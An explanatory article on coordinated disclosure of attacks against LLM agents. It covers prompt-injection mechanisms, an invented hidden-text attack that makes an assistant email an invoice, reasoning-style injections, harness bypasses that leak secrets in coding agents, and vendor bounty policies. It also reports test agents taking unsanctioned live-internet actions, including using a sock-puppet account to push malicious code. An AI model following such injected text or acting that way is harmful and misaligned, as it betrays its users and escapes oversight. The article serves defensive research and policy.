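# Responsible disclosure of attacks involving LLM agents: what researchers publish and what they withhold

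## What is there to publish when an LLM agent is attacked?

Coordinated disclosure, the newer name for responsible disclosure, means telling a product's maker privately about a security flaw and publishing the details only after a fix exists or an agreed period has run out. Security researchers argued for about two decades before settling its rules for ordinary software. They now have to decide how to handle attacks on large language models (LLMs), where the whole attack may be a paragraph of English. Many publish the finding and the defence but withhold the prompts that work best. Others release everything, or argue that secrecy protects nobody.

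The hardest cases involve LLM agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. A surrounding program scans the model's output for requests to use a tool (open this page, send this message), carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating until the task is complete. A bad sentence from an agent may therefore already have gone out as an email, whereas a chatbot only returns text to the person typing.

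### Why text can redirect an agent

An LLM agent receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page it has just opened as one stream of text. Labels mark where each part came from, and developers train their models to give a user's words more authority than words from a web page, but nothing in the model enforces the labels. David C compared this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms and have the database run them. Programmers can prevent this for good because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. An LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, so it has no such separation to enforce. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in his CV instructing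 a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model identifies the source of a text by its style rather than its labels. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model was attributing each token to the user, a tool, or its own earlier reasoning. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% under labels that marked every word as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal) rose from 2% where confusion about the source was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

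### Attacks on agents, and agents that attack

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. A jailbreak is input that a user writes to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Safeguard bypass is a broader term for any method that defeats a model's refusals or filters, including jailbreaks. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted 932 security papers and found jailbreaks in 712 of them and prompt injection in only 192. But attacks that hijack a system or its tools grew from 5% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026.

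*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* is Willison's running log of cases. In an entry from January 2026, a user asked the email assistant Superhuman to summarize recent mail, and an injection in one message made it submit content from dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a form the attacker controlled. The company fixed the flaw. An entry from March describes a coding agent from the data company Snowflake that ran hostile code after a user asked it to review a software repository.

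Research on offensive agents is a separate field. It studies LLM agents built to find and exploit weaknesses in other systems, which attack because that is their task and not because someone has hijacked them. Willison's log describes one case where this went wrong. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing agents on two hacking exercises, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 19 instances across 122 attempts, the agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and opened a second account to vouch for the first. These attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. The same agent also planned a prompt injection against other coding agents, so research on offensive agents overlaps with research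 on attacks against agents.

The publishable material from a study of an offensive agent is mostly software: the code and instructions that drive the model, the exploits it wrote, and the logs of its runs. If someone packages that software so that a user can choose the targets, it becomes an exploitation toolkit. A study of an attack *on* an agent produces more varied material.

### An invented example

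Marta runs a guesthouse and uses an LLM assistant with a browser and access to her mailbox. She asks it to summarise a supplier's page about heat pumps. The model requests the page, and the surrounding program fetches it and pastes the text into the model's input, labelled as tool output. Below the prices is a paragraph in white type on a white background, which Marta wouldn't notice but the model receives with the rest. Its author wrote it to make assistants like hers send the latest guest invoice to an outside address before finishing the summary.

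On most runs, the attack has no effect. On some, the model's next output is a request to use the email tool, and the program, which checks only that the request is well formed, sends the invoice. Marta still gets a good summary of heat pumps.

Now suppose that a researcher wrote the paragraph, that Marta and her guests are made up, and that the outside address belongs to her laboratory. The researcher counts a run as a success if the invoice leaves the mailbox. Her first paragraph succeeds in three runs out of a hundred. She rewrites it, keeps the changes that help, then has a program try several thousand variants, and ends with one that succeeds in sixty runs out of a hundred. She also finds a remedy that mostly works, which is removing the assistant's access to the email tool whenever its input contains a page from an unknown site.

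### What the study leaves behind

By the end she has ten things that she could publish or keep.

| Item | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding: a web page can make this assistant send out private mail | Take the assistant off the mailbox until there is a fix | Learn that the product is worth some effort, and little else |
| The mechanism: why the text works | Look for the same weakness in other products and design against the whole class | Write new attacks from the principle, given some skill |
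| The success rates | Compare models and decide how urgent the problem is | Pick the weakest model as a target |
| One sample payload (the exact text or file that carries an attack) | Confirm that the problem is real and see what hostile text looks like | Copy it, for whatever that particular sample is worth |
| Templates: payloads with blanks for the target and the goal | Produce test cases for their own product | Fill in the blanks for new victims without understanding why it works |
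| The full set of successful prompts | Rerun the whole test after a patch, or train a detector | Try one after another until something succeeds |
| The attack generator: code that produces new attack prompts for a given target | Test a defence against attacks it has never met | Make fresh prompts after the vendor has blocked the old ones |
| The test harness: the fake mailbox, the fake pages, the scoring code | Repeat the experiment on their own agent | Rehearse in private before touching a real target |
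| The transcripts of the runs | See where the agent went wrong and which log entries would have given the attack away | Lift the payloads out, and see which wordings nearly worked |
| The defence | Install it | Study it and build an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat |

Every row is dual use, meaning that it serves both defenders and attackers. The rows differ in how much work they leave to the attacker, and publishing one can reveal another. A raw transcript contains everything the model received, so a researcher who withholds her prompts but posts the transcripts has published the prompts. Iyer and colleagues list methods of generating attacks separately from the attacks themselves, so a search method and the strings it produces count as two entries. A researcher can release the method without printing any of the strings, but if the code runs as it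 stands, an attacker needs little more than computing time to produce them.

### Hand-written and optimised prompts

The first and last versions of the researcher's attack prompt may look similar to a casual reader. The first illustrates the attack. Anyone who understood the description could have written it, and current models mostly ignore it. The last is an optimised attack prompt, refined by search, training or repeated human attempts until it often succeeds. It incorporates what was learned from several thousand failures, which the description does not include.

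Ye and colleagues tested how much the wording of an injection matters, in a setup close to Marta's. An agent with command-line access and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a hidden injection. An ordinary injection extracted the file in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the hidden text also included a passage in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70%. A second model wrote each passage in a single attempt, without refining it against the target, so the figures don't show how far optimising the prompts could raise the rate. They do suggest that knowing the right class of attack can be as useful as having a particular prompt, which is a problem for anyone who plans to publish the class and withhold only the prompts.

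Willison's log for the summer of 2026 shows a similar gap in working products, where stock attacks can fail in large numbers while one built for the product succeeds. About 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret from it, and none succeeded. In August, Anthropic reported that all 720 injection attempts commissioned from an outside firm had failed against its current models in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automatic approval system switched on. Less than three weeks later, the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack he had built for that approval system. He says the attack works 80% of the time. A reader objected, and Willison agreed, that this was not classic prompt injection, because the agent runs a hostile file during ordinary work rather than following a web page's malicious instructions.

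This is why researchers withhold the optimised prompt more often than anything else. A reader can use it without understanding it, and most of the paper's argument doesn't depend on it. An attacker who starts from a finished prompt also produces far fewer failed tool calls. David C advises companies to log these failures because he expects that attackers will usually have to hone their attacks, and the failures may expose an attack early.

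### How software security arrived at 90 days

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the vendor privately and waited. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearinghouse for such reports founded in 1988, published nothing until a fix was ready. In his newsletter, the cryptographer Schneier (2001) wrote that vendors therefore had no reason to hurry, some threatened the people who reported flaws, and many flaws stayed open for years. Frustration with this led to full disclosure, which means publishing all details immediately, even if no fix exists. Those details often included a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attacker can exploit the flaw.

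Myrto (1994) proposed an early compromise on the mailing list Bugtraq, which was to tell the vendor first, then publish a partial account, then publish the full details about a week later. Such schemes lacked a date that the vendor could not move. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced that CERT/CC would now publish 45 days after the first report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches", with exceptions for unusual cases. Those 45 days would today be called an embargo, the agreed period during which details stay private.

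In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of flaws "information anarchy". Schneier replied that vendors dismiss vague reports as unreal and precise ones as theoretical, and act only when they see working code. But he also thought it irresponsible, "and possibly criminal", to distribute easy-to-use exploits, because they let unskilled people carry out attacks.

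The term "responsible disclosure" has itself been disputed. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) accused vendors of invoking it to put off fixes indefinitely, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. CERT/CC prefers "coordinated", and its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that "responsible" turns a practical problem into a question of good and bad people. The same page uses the term "limited disclosure" for what many LLM researchers now do, which is to publish some of the information and withhold the proof of concept or other technical details. For software, the purpose is to slow attackers down until users have a fix.

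The 90-day deadline comes mainly from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable, and Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team adopted a fixed deadline of 90 days, and Google (2015) extended it to the whole company. Google called the number "middle-of-the-road", with CERT/CC at 45 days, Yahoo at 90 and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for flaws, at 120. Google also had evidence that vendors could keep up, since they had fixed 85% of the team's first 154 resolved bugs within the deadline. Microsoft objected to any fixed period. Its head of security response argued in Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy* that publishing exploit details raises the risk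 for millions of customers.

Google kept the 90-day deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch on the way. Since 2021, Project Zero has also waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of Project Zero's reports. Other researchers had also adopted 90 days as a convention, though it was under growing strain.

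Project Zero also publishes proof-of-concept code. It defends this on the grounds that the code usually demonstrates only one link in a chain of several, and an attacker would need to do much more research to build the rest. An attack prompt leaves much less to do. To reuse the paragraph that made Marta's assistant send out an invoice, an attacker only has to change the address and put the paragraph on a page, although it may fail against another model, or against the same one after an update.

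## Can an attack prompt be reported and fixed like a software bug?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a report can locate a specific flaw, that the flaw has an owner who can fix it, and that the fix ends the exposure, at least for everyone who installs it, so that publishing the details afterwards does users little harm. All three assumptions hold for a website that runs database commands typed into its forms, but prompt injection fits each of them poorly.

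Suppose a researcher sends the maker of an AI assistant a paragraph that a program optimised to attack it. The company can block that paragraph the same day, but the program can search for another the next day, so blocking it doesn't fix the whole flaw. If the flaw is that the model can't reliably tell text on a web page from its user's instructions, then every other assistant has it too. It's also unclear who is responsible for fixing it, because one company may have trained the model, another may have built the assistant, and the user connected it to their mailbox.

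Ordinary bugs in agents can also go unfixed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers at AIR found in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, which all write and run code. Users of these agents can lock a plugin to a version that someone has reviewed. None of the four agents checked that it had loaded that version, so an attacker could swap in other code. The flaw is specific, and adding this check would fix it. AIR told all four vendors in June 2026. By mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI had shipped patches, but Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not. Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of patching it, which leaves existing installations exposed indefinitely.

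### Bargury's case for publishing injections

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, argued in April 2025 that private reporting is the wrong model for most injections. His essay is called *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. Vendors had set up programmes that ask researchers to report successful injections privately, which implies that publishing them is irresponsible. Bargury objects that blocking one prompt protects few users, because another will turn up, often on the same day. He says calling the problem "fixed" makes matters worse, because the companies that use the agent stop worrying about it.

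He thinks the main exposure comes from the agent's power: "Anything your agent can do for you, an attacker can do too". The ability to operate a whole computer makes an agent both useful and dangerous, and the vendor chose to sell an agent with that much power. He therefore treats a successful injection as a demonstration of what that choice entails. Customers need to see such demonstrations before they can decide how much risk to accept, and he doesn't expect vendors to hold back powerful features for safety without public scrutiny.

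Bargury would handle prompt injections the way security teams handle malware. Any general-purpose operating system can run a hostile program, and nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in their products. Instead, security teams tell one another about it as fast as they can. Vendors can correct mistakes in an agent's architecture, such as giving it a tool or a permission whose risks they hadn't noticed, so Bargury reserves private disclosure for those.

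The malware comparison is imperfect because, as Bargury himself notes, security teams actually share a virus's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Defenders can use the hash to recognise the file, but attackers can't run it. Nothing comparable exists for an injection. Changing one word of the text produces a different hash and may leave the attack just as effective, so a useful warning has to include the text or a close description of it. Virus writers alter their files too, but a published hash gives them nothing to start from.

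Bargury's own company, Zenity, has reported problems privately when the vendor could change something. It found that a hostile calendar invitation could make the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you*, Perplexity fixed the browser's side of the problem before Zenity published. Bargury still called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". Perplexity could limit what a hijacked agent was able to do in its browser without making the agent impossible to hijack.

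### What a vendor can do about a weakness it can't remove

A vendor can make successful attacks rarer and less damaging even if nobody can fix prompt injection. The assistant in Willison's log was still vulnerable to injection in principle, but it withstood about 6,000 hostile emails, and attackers who wanted its secret had to work much harder than Marta's attacker did.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that no model update will remove the weakness. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common design in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a safety classifier to guard it. If the vendor separates those powers, a single injected instruction can no longer make the agent act against its owner.

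Timing is the other objection to immediate publication. An attacker can use a working payload on the day it appears. A defender has to read it, test it against his own systems and then change something, and most users of an agent will never see it at all. Private notice is worth most when the vendor can act quickly. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a faulty permission check that Anthropic repaired within four days of hearing about it. Publishing on the first day would have exposed users for those four days and gained them very little. (How fast attackers really turn published details into attacks is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

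Bargury doesn't object to private reports of that kind, because a permission check is part of the architecture. The practical disagreement is therefore about how often a successful injection also exposes something the vendor can change. In 2026 Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security firm Novee, found that it did at all three vendors he tested.

### Meged and the harness

Meged attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own code repositories, using settings that the vendors shipped or recommended, so a customer's careless setup could not be to blame. The agents worked without a person approving each step. When a stranger posts a bug report on GitHub, a site where developers share code, such an agent reads the report and acts on it, on a machine that may also hold the project's access keys.

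The harness is the program around the model that carries out the model's requests and decides which of them need approval. Meged reported flaws in how the harness decides what to trust. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he said that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism". The harness might approve a command because it looked safe, then publish the output by default. Neither decision is wrong alone, but together they can put a secret on a public page.

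Fixing Anthropic's agent took three rounds, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Arent's account of Meged's talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The agent's harness ran commands through 23 checks. Meged found a permitted command that looked harmless to the checks but could start another program, which let him take every secret available to the workflow. Anthropic removed most of the commands. Meged then found that some supposedly harmless reading commands could open files outside the project folder. Anthropic first replied that this was outside its threat model (the attacks it designs the product to withstand), but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged found one, using a feature that published the agent's output, and Anthropic blocked that too.

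GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advisory on the last round. Anthropic had allowed Claude Code to fetch pages from certain websites without asking for permission, including all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models and files. A hijacked agent could therefore pass secrets to an attacker through the public download counts of files the attacker owned. GitLab lists the severity as 6.5 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), gives 6.0 on a newer version of the same scale and notes no exploitation as of late June.

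The advisory identifies the bad default, the affected versions and the fixed version. It contains no injection text because its readers don't need any. Anthropic could safely explain the mechanism because updated copies no longer had the flaw. Meged presented his full attack chains about seven weeks after the advisory came out.

Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in every round. He thinks the payments were right and the fixes competent, but he worries that paying for each bypass as if it were an isolated bug sends a "perverse signal" that the matter is closed, while the same researcher keeps finding new ways to break the same part of the design. Each patch also helped him decide where to look next, since he could see from it what Anthropic now considered safe.

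These rounds differ from Bargury's blocked prompts in that Meged had to find a new flaw each time, and he ended up with less. Someone who rewords a blocked prompt can get back everything the block took away. In the first round Meged could run programs of his choice, and by the last he could only leak data, a little at a time, through a download counter. The patches made attacks more difficult, but they also pushed him towards one that was much harder to notice, because it wrote nothing, left no logs and made no connection to a server of his own.

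Google responded to the report it received with a redesign. It published an advisory on 24 April 2026, and OSV's copy, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), lists the severity as 10.0, the highest possible score. Google listed two faults in Gemini CLI. When the agent ran unattended, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied the contents. In the mode that approves every action automatically, the agent also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed every command.

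Google changed both behaviours, although it expected this to break some customers' workflows. It told everyone running the agent unattended to review their settings by hand. It credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Meged prefers this approach because Google described the change as an update to its trust model, so customers can see that the problem was in the design.

The flaw at OpenAI was in a workflow that looks for duplicate bug reports. One agent read a stranger's report, and a second agent with more authority then worked in the same folder. The first agent could leave instructions in that folder that the second would accept as its own. According to Arent, OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the code and made the sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent runs, read-only.

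These repairs limited what could happen after a model had followed an injection, but none made a model better at recognising one. Microsoft (2026) reported the same kind of fault in Anthropic's GitHub tool, which removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands but did not put the agent's file-reading tool under the same restrictions.

Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors have patched everything Meged found. But Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The owners of those repositories have to change those configurations. Ordinary software has this problem too, since a patch protects only the people who install it and set it up properly.

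### Two public demonstrations

Johann Rehberger, whose later attack on Claude Code's approval system appears in Willison's log, spent August 2025 publishing flaws in AI products, most of them coding agents. He announced the series in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) on his blog, Embrace the Red, and published 29 posts in total. They covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer, among other products. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) called the series "fantastic and horrifying" because so many products were vulnerable to a type of attack people had been discussing for almost three years.

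On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published its *Exploit Brief*, in which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf describe a single attack. They altered a copy of an open-source library and asked a coding agent to check it for security problems. Text in the library's documentation made running a hostile program look like a routine part of the check, and the agent ran the program on the user's machine. The attack worked on Claude Code and Codex in optional modes where a classifier approves commands it judges safe.

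| | Month of AI Bugs, August 2025 | AI Now's demonstration, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Many separate flaws in more than a dozen products | One attack on two products, running four models |
| What came out | 29 posts, 18 of them with a video | A full account with the injected text, a video, and files to reproduce the attack with a harmless program in place of the hostile one |
| Were vendors told? | Yes, all of them, before publication | Yes, both, although the attack fell outside their disclosure policies |
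| What did vendors fix? | Many flaws, some within days; others were still open at publication | No patch at publication; AI Now thinks model updates can't fix it |

Rehberger's series fits the older rules quite well. He told each vendor first, and some ignored him for months or stopped answering. On the project's website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he gives accountability as one reason for drawing attention to unresponsive vendors. Schneier made much the same case for publication in 2001. The list of posts in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* gives only a rough idea of what was fixed. Two titles include "Fixed", and two carry numbers from CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

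One of those two numbers belongs to a Claude Code flaw that let an attacker read a file and send its contents out without the user's approval. The advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Ten months later Anthropic published its advisory on Meged's last finding, a flaw caused by an overly broad list of safe websites. Anthropic could correct each list, but an agent that works without constant approval needs some rule about what it may do unasked, and attackers can search any such rule for mistakes.

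AI Now's attack doesn't depend on a mistake of that sort. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same files also worked on GPT-5.5 and two other Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the weakness isn't limited to one vendor. Those two Claude models sometimes noticed something odd about the files but ran the program anyway. The brief reports that the researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate, so a reader can't tell how reliable it is. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that there was "no patch to wait for" and that it had seen no reports of real attackers using the method.

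No fix was coming, so the AI Now Institute had no reason to wait for one. It said it published before it had finished exploring the attack because users urgently needed a warning. It also wanted to influence government decisions, and in a separate brief for policymakers it urged them to reconsider using such agents for cyber defence in national security and critical infrastructure. Bargury similarly sees an injection as a demonstration for people deciding what to buy. Mahammadli accepts the finding but thinks it counts against one careless design, not against AI in defence generally.

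AI Now withheld the original program used in the attack. Its public files contain a harmless version, and AI labs and researchers can request the original. This prevents anyone from downloading the package and using it in an attack as it stands. But criminals can get hostile programs fairly easily, and the new part of the attack was the text that got the agent to run one. AI Now published that text, which researchers more often withhold.

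### Fixable flaws and standing weaknesses

A flaw is usually fixable if the vendor could change something so that the attack fails even when the model obeys the injected text. For example, Anthropic could stop approving an entire website, and Google could enforce the operator's list of commands. The researcher can then name the faulty component in a private report and agree to an embargo, and the vendor can later check that its repair works. If the only remedy is a model that doesn't follow the injected text, the attack exposes a standing weakness. The researcher should still tell the vendor, which may be able to lower the success rate, but an embargo that lasts until the weakness is fixed would never end.

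Whether an attack prompt can be fixed like a software bug depends partly on what the vendor is willing to give up. Anthropic or OpenAI could forbid an agent to run any program that comes with the code it is reviewing. That would probably stop AI Now's attack, but it would also stop the agent from running the project's own tests, which is much of what users want it for. AI Now similarly objects that the existing modes that ask a person to approve every step defeat the purpose of automation. A vendor can therefore describe an exposure as a deliberate trade-off while the researcher calls it a flaw, as happened between Anthropic and Meged over the reading commands until he showed that they could be used to steal secrets.

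A single finding can also contain both kinds of problem. Marta's assistant can send email while an unknown web page is in its input, and the vendor can fix that with the researcher's remedy. The researcher can report this flaw privately and describe it openly once the fix has reached users. After the fix, the researcher's optimised paragraph may still cause the model to request the email tool, though in this product the request will fail. In another company's assistant without this fix, the same paragraph may still cause the invoice to be sent out. The researcher therefore has to decide separately whether to print the paragraph, even after the vendor has patched the flaw.

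## Whom does a researcher tell, and how do vendors respond?

Marta's researcher has two things to report: the flaw in the assistant and the attack paragraph that works on the model behind it. A different company may have trained that model, and even a company that makes both may want the two reports sent to different places. Where she sends them affects who reads them, whether anyone pays her for them, and sometimes whether she may publish.

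### The routes

| Route | What it is for | Pay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bounty, or an unpaid disclosure programme | Flaws that break a product's security, such as a stranger reading a user's mail | Yes for a bounty | Jailbreaks and bad content usually don't qualify |
| Safety bounty | Safeguard bypasses on subjects the vendor chooses | Yes | The vendor may limit who takes part and what they publish |
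| Abuse form, safety mailbox or report button | Harmful or wrong output | No | The researcher may never hear back |
| Personal contact | Anything an employee agrees to pass on | No | It depends on finding someone willing |

Anthropic paid Meged for flaws of the kind in the first row, and the researcher's email flaw belongs in that row too. Her paragraph might fit any of the other rows or none, depending largely on how she describes it.

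### What 264 vendors accept

The best evidence on this comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025). Their paper, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists in nine product categories and left out businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms such as HackerOne, and through web searches. They found no way to report any kind of flaw to 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address. About 40% ran a bounty program, 16% took reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact.

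Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by what it accepted, excluded or promised. Two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages to check that the labels were clear. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One of them then labelled the rest.

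The policies treated different flaws very differently:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the attacker's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

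Vendors nearly always accept a report that describes a flaw by the security rule it breaks. They are less consistent about flaws that their policies define by the attack method, and they often reject those defined by bad content. A researcher would therefore do better to report that a stranger can read a user's email than to report a prompt injection, although both descriptions are true.

Among the vendors that explained their exclusions, eight wanted a demonstrable security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five objected that such results can't be reproduced reliably. Google said it refused jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. OpenAI wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google's point about the user's own session is reasonable for a chatbot,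 where the person who breaks the rules also reads the answer. It doesn't apply to Marta's assistant, because the attacker is someone else and the invoice leaves the mailbox.

Vendors' reporting channels are weakest for content problems. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about them. The incident figures come from a database that relies on press coverage and public submissions, so they probably overrepresent problems that make news. Piao and colleagues argue that vendors should track content problems through a dedicated channel, but they don't argue that bounties should cover them.

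Ten acceptances of prompt injection are few in a sample of 264, but a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, had nothing on AI flaws, yet Cursor had patched an injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, had also added LLM categories to their submission forms, so a researcher could file a report with 49 vendors whose policies didn't mention AI flaws, though she couldn't know in advance whether it would qualify.

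Policies have been changing quickly. The study found 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors in archived copies from 2018 to August 2025. The first was an exclusion by Tripadvisor, and in 2020 Asana, which makes project-management software, became the first to accept prompt injections. Seven companies made changes in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. Of the 33 bounty programs that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. The study ends before Meged's reports and the AI Now demonstration, so any vendor's terms may have changed since.

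### Bounties and the right to publish

Researchers who accept a vendor's bounty terms can lose control over publication. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both offer bounties for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The vendor grades her report against criteria she can't see, and she may not tell outsiders about it without express consent.

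A rule that requires the vendor's consent to publish is stricter than an embargo, which ends on a set date. It lets the vendor control the timetable, as vendors did before CERT/CC set its 45-day disclosure deadline in 2000. Secrecy is easier to defend for a jailbreak that yields weapons advice than for most flaws, since anyone who reads the jailbreak can use it until the safeguards improve. But the rule also requires consent to publish the bare finding that the safeguards failed, which would help customers and governments and be much less useful to an attacker than the jailbreak itself.

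Piao and colleagues report that Google refuses jailbreaks but has a separate bounty for abuse risks, with its own way of scoring impact and probability. A researcher with an attack on Gemini may have to argue that it is product abuse and not a jailbreak, which is hard when the same text is both.

Gleave's organisation has better access than most outsiders. Even so, he reports that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on the finding. His account is an opinion piece about a system he works in, so it is useful mainly for showing how the process looks to an experienced tester.

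Researchers also worry about legal action. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith and within its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Jailbreak testers have particular reason to want one, because they ask models for things the developer forbids, which looks like misuse from the outside. Shayne Longpre and co-authors called for a safe harbour for AI evaluation in 2024, and in 2025 proposed how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. Piao and colleagues cite both proposals and link them to calls for standard reports, legal protection and a way to pass a report along the supply chain to everyone it concerns.

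British officials have encouraged vendors to open more of these channels. In the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far ordinary software disclosure methods could apply to safeguard bypasses. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they suggested principles for programmes that pay for bypasses and for programmes that only receive them. They also warned that developers might mishandle reports if they didn't get their security management and disclosure processes in order before starting a programme.

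Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two officials who wrote the advice thought the new OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could be a useful strategy. Bounties that work as Gleave describes let more people look for bypasses, but the public may never hear what those people found, so the title's phrase "public disclosure" overstates how open they are.

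### When one attack affects many vendors

Flaws in an application built on another company's model are harder to report, because the application's maker may be unable to change the model and the researcher may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers mentioned AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. They recommend that application makers forward reports to the model provider or say publicly which models they use. Marta's researcher would probably write to both companies and let them decide who should handle the report.

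Some attacks work against most of the industry at once. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied how an eavesdropper could infer the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation without sending a prompt. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider or anyone else watching the connection can still see the size and timing of each piece. The researchers trained classifiers to use these patterns to guess whether a conversation was about money laundering. They projected that for 17 of 28 models, an eavesdropper could identify at least 5–20% of such conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

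McDonald and Bar Or began telling vendors in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix the problem, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or published in November, with their source code. They say they notified 28 providers, but the 28 models in their results came from only 11 hosting companies, so it is hard to tell what share of vendors responded. They name only the companies that fixed the problem, so a customer of any other company can't tell whether it refused, ignored the message or is still working on a fix.

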